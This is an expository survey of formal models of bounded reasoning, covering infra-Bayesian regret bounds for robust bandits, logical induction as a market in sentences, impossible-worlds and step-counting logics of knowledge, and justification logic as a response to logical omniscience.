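Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a regret bound for a computationally efficient learner. Arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls of any dimension, and the reward is a known linear function of x and y. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, that the average outcome for arm x must satisfy. For every arm, the equations must have a solution strictly inside the outcome ball, and a margin S measures how far the set of solutions is from only touching the ball's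 surface. For every true hypothesis in the class and any number of rounds T, the learner's regret is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant in front of √T is polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of the rewards. The learner's running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description.

With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large, so regret per round falls to about a tenth. No learner can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes an older problem with a known lower bound of that order.

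A simpler version of the algorithm shows why a partial hypothesis can be enough:

1. The learner keeps a region of combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The region starts out very small.
2. It picks an arm for which the region contains no outcome, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome in the region is best, and plays it n times.
3. If the average outcome lies inside the region, the average reward was at least V* minus about 1/√n.
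4. If the average outcome lies outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it. This happens only about log n times.

The learner may never discover everything the adversary is allowed to do, but it does not need to know about moves the adversary never makes. This version has regret of order T^(2/3). The language model GPT-6 Astra, working from the authors' notes, improved the bound to √T by ending a block of plays as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the region.

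Kosoy had already proved a √T bound for a wider class of linear problems, but without an efficient algorithm. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z. They also covered problems in which actions change the state of the world. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is of order √(H²S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. They did not address computing time.

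### A true hypothesis that may be incomplete

All these theorems assume that the class contains a true hypothesis, as Kosoy and Pathak state. Here, a hypothesis is true if, after any history and for any action, the actual distribution of outcomes belongs to the set the hypothesis allows. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still assumes realizability, but in a weaker form.

The weaker requirement can still make a large difference. The agent that considered only "75% heads" and "25% heads" swung between them forever when the coin was fair. The hypothesis "between 25% and 75% heads on each toss" is true of that coin and of one whose bias changes from toss to toss. An agent that relies on it will pay £1 for a ticket on heads only if the ticket pays more than £4. If its class also contains "between 45% and 55%", the agent can learn to accept any ticket that pays more than about £2.22. Several hypotheses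 can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well, on average, as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis.

Partial hypotheses also help with patterns too complicated for the agent to represent. Suppose each bit in a sequence is 1 if its position is square-free (not divisible by any square number above 1) and 0 otherwise. No machine with finitely many states can produce this sequence. But the partial hypothesis "every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0" is true, and a small machine can keep track of those positions, which make up a third of the total. An agent that bets on 0 there and declines every other bet never loses, and it wins a third as often as an agent that knows the full pattern.

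An agent can always satisfy realizability by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, which no sequence of outcomes can refute. But under that hypothesis V* is the worst possible reward, so a bound on regret guarantees no more than that reward. For the bound to be useful, the class must contain a hypothesis that is both true and informative. Even "anything may happen" covers only the outcomes on the agent's list. If Ava's list contains only red and black cards, none of her credal sets allows for a green joker.

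### Pessimism and traps

Proponents of the maximin rule argue that it need not paralyze an agent, even though something terrible could follow from almost any act, because the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can weigh the hypotheses by a prior. Suppose a gambler gives 95% probability to the machine working normally and 5% to an earthquake that may leave her with nothing, whichever arm she pulls. Assuming the worst about the earthquake, she values an arm worth v in normal conditions at 0.95 × v + 0.05 × 0. The earthquake lowers the value of every arm but does not affect which is best.

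This works only because she gave the earthquake a weight. If she had put "normal" and "earthquake" into one set without weights, every arm would have a lower expectation of 0, and she would have no reason to prefer one. The agent in the trap experiment had no weights for "safe" and "risky", which is why it did badly in safe worlds. So the modeller no longer needs a prior for everything, but has to decide which possibilities get weights, and that decision can matter as much as a prior.

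A low bound on regret also permits some careless behaviour when things go well. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that leaving the lights on overnight costs £1, and knows only that customers spend between £0 and £10 a day. The most the shopkeeper can guarantee is £0 a day, by turning the lights off. If customers spend £5 every day, a shopkeeper who leaves the lights on every night still makes £4 a day. This is more than the guarantee, so the shopkeeper has no regret by the theory's definition, despite wasting £1 a night. Proponents answer that a natural learning algorithm would follow a sensible plan for some hypothesis that fits the evidence, and that no such plan wastes money. This is plausible, but the regret bounds do not guarantee it.

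Irreversible mistakes are a separate difficulty. Suppose one of two doors leads to a good life and the other to a bad one, with no way back, and the agent's two hypotheses disagree about which is which. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses. Precise Bayesian learners face the same problem, and infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve it. The problem does not arise in the bandit theorems because every arm is available again in the next round. Even the "trap" in the experiment is reversible, since an agent can stop pulling that arm at any time.

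### What the agent still has to compute

The efficient algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak depends on the exact form of the problem. They prove that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every case quickly. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Another allows the arms to form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. They also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

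Proponents argue that partial hypotheses can take little memory and computation to store and evaluate, because the agent can describe only the simple regularities in a complicated world. That answers the complaint that no agent can hold a complete model of its surroundings, but it does not remove logical omniscience, because the lower expectation reflects everything that follows from the hypothesis. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that bit 2 is 1 if the quadrillionth binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. Every distribution in its credal set then gives probability 1 to the correct value of bit 2, whether or not the agent has had time to calculate it. A looser hypothesis could leave bit 2 open, but it would then omit the fact that a calculation would determine it.

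## Giving probabilities to sentences

Without time to compute the quadrillionth binary digit of π, most people would say there is a 50% chance that it is 1. Credences over possible worlds rule this answer out, because the digit is the same in every world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose output we have to guess. If we know its program but not its input, we need to observe something to learn more about the output. If we know both, we can work the output out by thinking, but we may not have enough time. Probability theory describes only the first kind of uncertainty.

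Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is 7". An agent that gives D a credence of 10% breaks the laws of probability whether D is true or false, because these laws require certainty about every mathematical truth. The agent is also vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money, because anyone who has computed the digit can offer a bet that the agent will accept and must lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every Dutch book.

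An agent can avoid this certainty by assigning its credences to sentences. It can then give "1 + 1 = 2" and D different credences even if both are true in exactly the same worlds.

### No program can be coherent about arithmetic

Credences are coherent with a theory if every theorem gets 1, every sentence that the theory refutes gets 0, and the credence in p is always the sum of the credences in "p and q" and "p and not-q". MIRI notes that for a rich enough theory, such as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute credences like these. The reason is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem:

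1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences for every sentence of arithmetic.
2. Go through all the sentences in order and build up a collection. For each sentence, add either it or its negation, choosing one that keeps the credence in the whole collection above 0.
3. This is always possible, because the credence in the collection so far is the sum of the credences in the two enlarged collections.
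4. The collection never contradicts the theory, since a contradiction would have a credence of 0.
5. A program could therefore produce a consistent set of sentences that includes the theory and settles every question in arithmetic. Gödel's theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it, rules this out.

So an agent's credences must be either uncomputable or incoherent. Its credences can swing wildly if it takes the obvious approach of starting with incoherent credences and updating them by Bayes' rule whenever somebody proves something. This is because none of its hypotheses is correct, as with the agent that had two false hypotheses about a fair coin.

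### Relaxing the laws of probability

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's credences need to respect only the logical relations the person knows about. Someone who has not noticed that p implies q may be more confident of p than of q, but must correct this after learning of the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what the credences should be before the person learns of such relations. If someone hasn't computed a distant digit of π, Hacking's rule allows them a credence of 10% that it is 7, but also allows 99%.

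In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed an account of how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts the shift, this counted strongly in favour of the new theory. Bayes' rule cannot explain why, because updating on something already certain changes no credences. Garber suggested that physicists had learned a logical fact, "general relativity implies the shift". He treated this as a separate sentence with its own credence, and required that anyone certain of both the theory and the implication also be certain of the shift. His agents can be unsure what a theory implies, but they still know every logical truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not".

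In 2004 Haim Gaifman required coherence only within a limited set of sentences, those the agent is dealing with. The agent's credences have to respect a proof only if every line of the proof is in this set. If Nina's set includes "8,633 is composite" but not "8,633 = 89 × 97", her credences don't have to respect the shortest proof that 8,633 is composite, because it uses that equation.

Skipper and Bjerring complain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that some proposals only replace logical omniscience with another logical idealization, which fairly describes Garber's proposal. They want to keep a role for the laws of probability while accounting for what an agent can infer with limited cognitive resources. Garrabrant and colleagues take more from Hacking, who also suggested weakening the Dutch book test. In their version, an agent has to be safe only from bets that a fast program could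 find.

### A market in sentences

Imagine a market that is open every day and sells shares in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent sets the prices and has to buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. A price of 30 cents represents a credence of 30%.

A slow prover adds a finite number of theorems to its list each day. By day n, for instance, it may have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent trades with programs called traders. A trader's order for day n states how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and that number must vary continuously with the prices. The trader must produce the order in time polynomial in n. A trader's rule need not depend on what the sentences mean. For example, one simple trader buys whichever of p and "not-not-p" is cheaper and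 sells the other.

Since the prover may take a long time to settle a sentence, or may never settle it, the definition uses worlds to value shares in the meantime. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" and that the prover has not yet refuted. These are possible worlds in a much weaker sense. Early on, "8,633 is composite" is false in some of them. A sentence beginning with "every" counts as a single unit, so a world can also make "every number has this property" true and one of its instances false, until the prover lists a theorem that connects them.

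A trader exploits the market if the value of its cash and shares has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all worlds not yet refuted on each day. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and the prover lists this sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share every day.

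1. On day 9 it has spent $4.50. In an unrefuted world where the sentence is false, its shares are worthless, so it has lost $4.50. This is the worst it ever does.
2. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every unrefuted world. The trader has gained $5 by day 10 and $500 by day 1,000.
3. Its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

Worlds matter most for sentences that the prover will never settle. Suppose it can prove "p or q" but neither p nor q. A trader buys ten shares in p at 20 cents each and ten in q at 30 cents each, spending $5 in total. Once the prover lists "p or q", the shares are worth at least $10 in every unrefuted world. If shares paid out only when their sentences were proved, these shares would never pay anything. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that such a market would predict provability, whereas valuing shares by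 worlds lets unprovable sentences have prices above zero and makes the prices of p and "not-p" add up to $1.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion no matter which theory the prover uses. Each day the program constructs one large trader, called the trading firm, and finds prices at which the firm makes almost no money.

1. The program lists every possible polynomial-time trader by pairing each computer program with each polynomial time limit. On day n it considers the first n traders.
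2. It gives each trader a series of budgets: $1, $2, $3 and so on. For each budget, it scales down the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than this amount in any unrefuted world.
3. It combines all these budgeted traders into the firm. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm can never lose more than $2.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

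The gains allowed in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all days, so the firm cannot exploit the market. No single trader can exploit it either. If one could, the firm would receive a share of that trader's unlimited gains in proportion to the trader's weight and lose at most $2 on the others, so the firm could exploit the market too.

The prices in step 4 depend on the firm's orders, which depend in turn on the prices, so we must prove that such prices exist. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The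 program tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough.

For example, suppose one trader with a weight of 1/2 orders 0.8 − x shares of a sentence at price x, and another with a weight of 1/4 orders 0.2 − x. (A negative number means selling.) Their combined order is ½(0.8 − x) + ¼(0.2 − x) = 0.45 − 0.75x, which is zero at a price of 60 cents. This is closer to 80 cents, where the first trader's order is zero, than to 20 cents, where the second's is, because the first trader has more weight.

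If orders could be discontinuous, the market might have no stable price for a sentence such as "my price on day n is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. With continuous orders, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents as n grows, much as a reflective oracle answers at random when any definite answer would be wrong.

### What a logical inductor learns

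The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when it was low and sell it when it was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. A logical inductor's prices don't allow this strategy, so its credences cannot oscillate forever.

The limits are also coherent. Every theorem's price approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the theorem after the prover had listed it. Similar traders enforce the other laws of probability. This does not conflict with the incompleteness argument, because the prices a program can compute on any given day are not fully coherent, and no program can compute all the limits. Sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes have limits strictly between $0 and $1. For example, the price of "Peano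 arithmetic is consistent" does not approach $1, no matter how many searches for a contradiction find nothing.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. A program could meet much of it by giving each sentence a credence of 0 until somebody proves it and 1 afterwards. More interestingly, logical inductors learn patterns in theorems before they have proofs. For any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs get longer much faster than the prover can find them.

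Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory cannot prove this general claim. For each n, let sentence n be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The prover can prove sentence n by running the program on input n, but this might take 2ⁿ days.

1. Suppose the price of sentence n on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n.
2. A trader could buy a share on one of these days, wait for the prover to confirm the sentence, and then do the same again.
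3. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk.
4. It would exploit the market, so from some day on, the price of sentence n on day n is always at least 90 cents. The same argument works for any price below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The inductor also learns how sentences are related. Its prices for "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" eventually add up to about $1, even while it cannot yet determine which of the three is true.

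For far digits of π, there is no such pattern to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth is a number with far more digits than there are particles in the universe. It is easy to write down "the digit at position n in this list is 7" and hopeless to check it. Assume that no trader can pick out cases in which a 7 is more or less likely than one in ten. The price of sentence n on day n then approaches 10 cents:

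1. Suppose it were below 8 cents on infinitely many days.
2. A trader could buy one share at a time on such days, each time waiting until the prover had determined the digit.
3. One share in ten would pay $1. The trader would receive 10 cents per share on average and pay at most 8, so its gains would grow without limit.
4. If the price were above 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

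When the prover finally reaches a digit, the price of that sentence moves towards $0 or $1.

These theorems concern sequences, and we can infer little from them about any one sentence on any one day. If we take a logical inductor and set all its prices to zero on day 23, the result still satisfies the criterion. An inductor may therefore give D almost any price for a long time.

### No useful deadlines

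Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal", but do not specify it because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries prices. The budgets alone make the algorithm slow, because to limit a trader's losses the program goes through the combinations of truth values that the prover has not refuted. With 300 logically independent sentences there can be 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, the same number that made Pollock's explicit list of worlds impossible to store.

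Nor can anyone compute in general how long an inductor will take to recognize a theorem:

1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem.
2. To test a sentence, search for a proof and, at the same time, look for a price that misses one of its deadlines.
3. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will find a proof.
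4. If it is not, its price converges to less than $1 and will miss the deadline for some small margin.
5. This procedure would determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. For a theory like Peano arithmetic, no program can do that.

This result does not rule out useful bounds for restricted kinds of sentences, but the theory does not supply any. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory places no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a particular task requires. Someone trying to factor 82,717 in ten seconds would learn nothing from the theory about what to believe when the time runs out. Garrabrant and colleagues see their algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff's, that might inspire practical methods. Unlike Solomonoff's, it can run on a computer.

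### From credences to decisions

A logical inductor has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that face a series of decisions, which may involve betting on digits of π or playing against other agents. In this theory, hypotheses compete by promising rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards.

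Suppose an agent chooses each day between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is 7. One hypothesis is that taking the ticket will earn an average of 50 cents. Another is that taking the cash will earn 20 cents. When the agent tests the first hypothesis by taking the ticket, it earns about 10 cents a day, so it learns to take the cash. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents come to value such lotteries at their expected reward, whether the outcomes are random or only look random to the agent.

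The theory also includes a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they play against one another. Folk theorems typically show that repeated play can settle on many different outcomes, including cooperation. The theory does not require an agent to foresee every consequence of an option, because the agent can learn from results. But an agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often only if it keeps getting chances to do so, so the theory offers little guidance about choices that cannot be undone.

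### Sentences that are only partly true

A logical inductor can be unsure whether a sentence is true, but every sentence is still either true or false in each of its worlds. Ngo (2024), in *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, rejects this assumption and holds that ideal reasoning should use models instead of separate propositions, and should allow degrees of truth between true and false. This objection depends little on whether logical induction counts as a form of Bayesianism.

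Newton's theory of gravity illustrates the appeal of this view. Physicists are certain that the theory is not exactly true, so a Bayesian should give it a credence of about 0. Yet engineers rely on it every day, and it is much closer to the truth than most theories with the same credence. Ngo also gives everyday examples, such as "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house", which may be roughly true but false if taken precisely.

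John Wentworth replied in the comments that vague statements do not need intermediate truth values. People interpret a word like "large" differently in different contexts, and a single number for how true "this is large" is would hide that variation. Wentworth holds that a proposition has meaning only within an agent's own probabilistic model. The model can include a variable for what a speaker meant, and the agent can be uncertain about its value as it can about any other variable.

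Ngo replied with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend may never have considered whether this includes a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers, or have all been frozen for later revival. If so, there may be no fact about what the statement meant. Ngo asked what could resolve the agent's remaining uncertainty once it knew everything about the physical world.

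Wentworth replied that nothing would, and that this is not a problem. In a standard model of an ideal gas, the temperature is a variable that determines how widely the particles' speeds are spread. The model contains nothing to observe except the particles, and even someone who knew the velocity of every one could only estimate the temperature. With 10,000 particles, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.8%. The temperature variable is still useful, and so is a variable for what the friend meant.

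This shows that a Bayesian model can contain uncertainty that no observation would remove, but not that such uncertainty correctly describes the friend, who in Ngo's view did not mean any one of the possible things. Abram Demski partly defended degrees of truth, mainly because they help with self-referential sentences such as "this sentence is false". That defence requires degrees of truth to vary continuously, just as logical induction requires traders' orders to. Wentworth agreed about self-reference but expected the result to look basically Bayesian. Ngo later put more weight on reasoning with whole models and less on degrees of truth, calling most formal accounts of them "pretty useless".

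Wentworth confirmed that the discussion assumed logical omniscience. The dispute is therefore about a different problem, which would remain even if an agent could compute every consequence of its beliefs.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth's account leaves out changes to the model itself. If an agent's model cannot express a proposition, the agent cannot give it a meaningful probability. Before the friend had heard of uploading, no variable in the friend's model could have represented it. Wentworth usually answers questions about rival models by comparing how well each predicts the evidence. That works for models the agent already has, but it does not produce new ones. A logical inductor has the same limitation, since it assigns probabilities only to the sentences of one fixed language. It can get better at recognizing patterns in old data, but it finds them by trying every fast program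 in turn. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "sheer brute force" and contrast it with Einstein's work on general relativity, where the hard part was inventing the theory. Degrees of truth do not solve this problem either, because an agent cannot judge how true a model is before thinking of it.

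## How much logical ability a model should require

A good model of knowledge should let an agent miss distant consequences of what she knows, but not obvious ones. Suppose Tess knows that a green lamp is lit and has read a hundred rules, in random order, each of the form "if this lamp is lit, so is that one". In the right order, the rules lead from the green lamp to a red one in a hundred steps. We would not expect Tess to know straight away that the red lamp is lit. But if the first step leads from the green lamp to a blue one, it would be odd for her to know that rule and not know that the blue lamp is lit.

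### Why small steps add up

An agent who knows the axioms of a complete proof system for logic and never misses a one-step inference is logically omniscient. This follows by induction on the length of proofs. If she knows the conclusion of every proof shorter than a given one, she knows the premises of that proof's last step, so she also knows its conclusion.

The argument also works backwards. If Tess doesn't know that the red lamp is lit, then somewhere along the chain she knows that one lamp is lit and knows the rule that leads to the next, but doesn't know that the next is lit. So a modeller can't assume both that Tess doesn't know the red lamp is lit and that she never misses a single step. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, uses this version against modellers who hope to make impossible worlds or awareness sets respect only easy inferences.

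### Why subtle impossibilities become blatant

A modeller could ask for less. Perhaps a competent agent can miss a one-step consequence, as long as she never takes an obvious contradiction seriously. In a letter to Graham Priest, David Lewis distinguished subtly impossible situations, which he could reason about, from blatantly impossible ones, which he rejected, and admitted that he did not understand the distinction. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes it precise for sentences built with "not" and "if … then":

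- A world is a set of sentences, and the sentences in the set are true there.
- A world is maximal if it contains A or ¬A for every sentence A. Otherwise it is partial.
- A world is impossible if no assignment of truth values to the basic sentences makes everything in it true.
- An impossible world is blatantly impossible if it takes at most one application of a rule to reach a contradiction, meaning some sentence together with its negation. Otherwise it is subtly impossible.

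The set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} is subtly impossible, because it takes two uses of modus ponens to reach a contradiction. It is also partial, since it contains neither B → C nor its negation. Making it maximal requires adding one of them, and either one makes the impossibility blatant. If we add B → C, then B and B → C yield C in one step, which contradicts ¬C. If we add ¬(B → C), then A and A → (B → C) yield B → C in one step, which contradicts the added sentence.

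Bjerring proves that this always happens, so every maximal impossible world is blatantly impossible. The main steps are:

1. Suppose a set contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every A, and contains A → B exactly when it lacks A or contains B. These conditions match the truth tables. If we count the basic sentences in the set as true and all others as false, every sentence in the set comes out true, so the set is possible.
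2. An impossible world must therefore violate one of these conditions.
3. If a maximal world violates the condition on negation, it contains both A and ¬A.
4. If it contains A → B and A but lacks B, it contains ¬B because it is maximal. Modus ponens gives B, a contradiction.
5. If it lacks A → B although it lacks A or contains B, then it contains ¬(A → B) together with ¬A or B. One step from ¬(A → B) gives both A and ¬B, again a contradiction.

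A modeller who uses only maximal worlds must therefore either exclude blatantly impossible worlds, which leaves no impossible worlds and makes the agent logically omniscient, or include them, in which case nothing in the space of worlds guarantees that the agent can reason at all. Bjerring stipulates that the inference in the last step counts as a single step, but allowing agents two or three steps would lead to the same result. The theorem covers only propositional logic. Bjerring thinks similar results are likely for stronger logics, which would be needed to cover Nina's ignorance about 8,633.

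The theorem does not apply to partial worlds, and Bjerring leaves open whether they can model competent agents. The set of four sentences above shows that a partial world can be subtly impossible, but that set also contains A and A → (B → C) without containing B → C. An agent who cannot rule this world out does not know B → C, even if she knows both premises. By the induction, every world that is not closed under logical consequence leaves out some one-step consequence of what it contains. Partial worlds can therefore keep an agent from accepting blatant contradictions, but she will still miss some obvious conclusions.

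### Is there a fact about which step she misses?

In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) accepts that Tess misses an obvious conclusion but denies that anyone can say which one. He compares the problem to the sorites paradox. A party guest who takes three sweets is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. Similarly, Tess's knowledge ends somewhere between the green lamp and the red one, but it is indeterminate where.

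In Jago's models, a world lists some sentences as true and some as false, and may omit others. A world's rank is the number of lines in the shortest proof that its lists cannot both be right. A world that lists the same sentence as true and as false has rank 1, and a consistent world has infinite rank. An agent considers a world possible only if its rank is above some threshold. The threshold is vague, like the height at which a person counts as tall.

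The ranks also measure how trivial an inference is. One takes a world that accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, and counts the lines needed to refute it:

| Inference | Lines |
|---|---|
| From "A and B" to A | 2 |
| From A and "if A then B" to B | 3 |
| From "if A then B" and not-B to not-A | 5 |
| From "not both A and B" to "not-A or not-B" | 7 |

An inference is trivial if this number is no higher than the threshold. Jago proves that if an agent determinately knows the premises of a trivial inference, it is never determinate that she fails to know its conclusion:

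1. The premises are true at every world she considers possible.
2. None of these worlds lists the conclusion as false, because its rank would then be too low. At worst, some impossible worlds are silent about it.
3. Because her knowledge is vague, there are several acceptable ways to make precise which worlds she considers possible. One of them leaves out the impossible worlds that are silent about the conclusion.
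4. Made precise in that way, she knows the conclusion. So it is not determinate that she doesn't.

People should not assert what is indeterminate, so nobody can rationally point to a lamp and say it is the one Tess missed. According to Jago, this explains why the rule "people know the trivial consequences of what they know" sounds right although it is false.

Jago wants to avoid writing this principle into a model by hand, but the third step comes close to doing so because it assumes that leaving out the silent worlds is always acceptable. The comparison with greed is also more convincing for people than for programs. If a step-logic program works through the lamp rules and stops at tick 57, it has reached the 57th lamp after the green one but not the 58th, and this boundary is not vague. Jago counts a belief as implicit if an attentive agent would assent when asked, so he could say that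 the program already implicitly believes the 58th lamp is lit. But if answering takes one more tick, this only moves the sharp boundary one lamp further.

In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring criticizes an earlier version of Jago's ranking, from 2009. Bjerring defines an obvious truth as one that the agent can prove in at most n steps, and argues that we are unlikely to find a space of worlds that respects this definition. Bjerring concludes that to describe ordinary agents, we must give up the principle that gaining information always means eliminating possibilities, and vice versa.

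### Competence as what an agent can reach

Rasmussen thinks the problem arises because these models describe what an agent knows at one moment and leave out how she reasons. He requires that an agent's knowledge not be closed under any non-trivial logical law. He also requires that if she knows the premises of a valid inference and the rule it uses, she can infer the conclusion, given sufficient resources.

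His logic has an operator for each inference rule. ⟨MP⟩^μ K(q) means that the agent knows q after some application of modus ponens, which costs her μ units of time. The distribution principle then becomes:

K(p) ∧ K(p → q) → ⟨MP⟩^μ K(q)

If each application takes Tess two seconds, she can know that the blue lamp is lit after two seconds and that the red one is lit after 200. Applying the principle repeatedly no longer makes her omniscient, because each application adds to the time she needs. Unlike Duc's operator for "after some course of thought", Rasmussen's notation also records which rules she used and in what order.

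The two requirements are weak, because Rasmussen's proof shows that an agent who knows no inference rules meets both trivially. The modeller has to decide which rules an agent knows and how much effort each one takes, so the logic can describe her ability but does not determine how much she should have.

Rasmussen also assumes that agents keep what they know while they reason, which he admits requires a perfect memory and an unchanging environment. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) argue in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that even under these conditions, agents can lose knowledge by reasoning. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her. A reliable professor has told her Theorem 2, but on this rare occasion the professor is wrong. When Beth works out that the two theorems are inconsistent, she reasonably concludes that the tutor may have made a mistake,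 and stops believing Theorem 1. Her reasoning was flawless, but she lost her knowledge of Theorem 1 instead of learning that Theorem 2 is false.

Rasmussen left the semantics for later work. He planned to allow impossible worlds of every kind and to represent an inference as a move from one model to another. Solaki has since built a logic along these lines. Bjerring, writing with Skipper, also came to treat logical omniscience as a problem about reasoning over time.

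### Making the cost of knowledge visible

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that most alternatives to the standard model only add a filter that lets an agent know some facts and not others. Such a filter cannot explain why most adults can work out how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, while nobody had worked this out for chess when they wrote. The rules settle the answer in both games, but chess takes far more reasoning.

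They propose a test for a logic of knowledge, in two versions:

- **Weak test:** whenever the logic proves that an agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose size is at most polynomial in the size of that knowledge claim.
- **Strong test:** a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from the knowledge claim.

A short theorem can have a very long proof, so the size that matters is the size of the knowledge claim, not of F, the statement known. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its known proof is very long. A claim to know the theorem should therefore include some indication of how much work the proof takes.

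Standard modal logics almost certainly fail:

1. If F is a theorem, so is K(F), by necessitation.
2. K(F) is only one symbol longer than F.
3. To pass the weak test, a logic would therefore need a proof of every theorem F that is at most polynomial in the size of F itself.
4. The theorems include every tautology of propositional logic. If they all had short proofs that a program could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

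Passing the strong test would require a fast method for recognizing tautologies, which would mean that P equals NP. Restricting necessitation to axioms does not help, because the logic still has the same theorems, only with longer proofs. Duc's logic has the same difficulty, because the formula "after some course of thought, the agent knows F" is only a fixed number of symbols longer than F, however much thought the agent needs.

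A logic can pass if its knowledge claims contain more information about the proof. Artemov and Kuznets add this information in stages:

| What a knowledge claim records | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent knows F | Fails unless NP = co-NP | Fails unless P = NP |
| How many steps it takes to learn F | Passes, if proofs are measured in lines | Not shown |
| Also how the steps fit together | Passes, even if proofs are measured in symbols | Not shown |
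| Also which axioms the agent uses | Passes | Passes |

The last row is a fragment of justification logic, in which "the agent knows F" becomes "t is a justification for F". The term t records the reasoning. If s justifies "A implies B" and t justifies A, then s·t justifies B. An algorithm can quickly rebuild the proof from the term, because the term contains the axioms and the order of the steps.

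The results depend on how one measures size. In the second row, a claim that F takes a million steps counts as a million symbols long. If the number were written in the usual way, it would need only seven digits, and the argument would fail. The test also covers only knowledge of theorems. Artemov and Kuznets leave the conclusions an agent draws from particular assumptions, such as Tess's rules, for future work.

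A logic can pass the test and still describe an agent with unlimited ability. In the step-counting logic of the second row, every theorem is knowable in some number of steps, but that number can be astronomical. The test ensures that the modeller can see how much reasoning a piece of knowledge requires. A modeller who wants to describe an agent with a deadline still has to add a limit.

### Which consequences need no reasoning

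Hawke and colleagues ask a different question: what must anybody who knows p also know, regardless of how well they can reason? They judge each closure principle separately:

| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If you know "p and q", you know p | Holds | p is part of what you know |
| If you know p, you know "p or q" | Fails | q may introduce a new topic |
| If you know p and know "if p then q", you know q | Fails | You may know the premises in separate frames of mind |
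| If you know p, you still know it after learning q | Fails | q may give you a reason to doubt p |

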